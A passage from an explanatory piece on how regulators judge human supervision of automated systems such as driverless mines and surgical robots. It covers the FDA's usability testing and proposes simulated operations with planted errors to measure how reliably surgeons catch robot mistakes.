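| Western Australia's code for driverless mines | Safe shutdown if part of the system fails | None as such, but the whole system should be at least as safe as a mine with drivers |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. The mining code comes closest to judging supervision by its results, because a mine whose controllers kept making dangerous mistakes would be less safe than one with drivers. A clinical trial can do something similar for a surgical robot, since it measures how patients fare when the surgeon and the robot work together. But only 19 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues graded were cleared with clinical data. Good trial results also can't show whether the surgeon prevented any injuries or the robot made few mistakes.

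The FDA's 2016 general guidance on human factors asks manufacturers to test a device by watching people use it. It recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, who carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. These tests can show that a stop button is in the wrong place or an alarm is confusing. They are much less suited to finding rare errors, because even if all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%.

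Simulated operations with planted errors would test supervision more directly, and a regulator could require manufacturers to run them. Surgeons who catch fewer than 90% of errors would have less than a 5% chance of catching the first 29 in a row, so doing so would support the claim that their catch rate is at least 90%. If they missed one, the test would need about 46 errors to support the same claim. This would not be a large addition for a robot that the FDA already expects manufacturers to test in detail.
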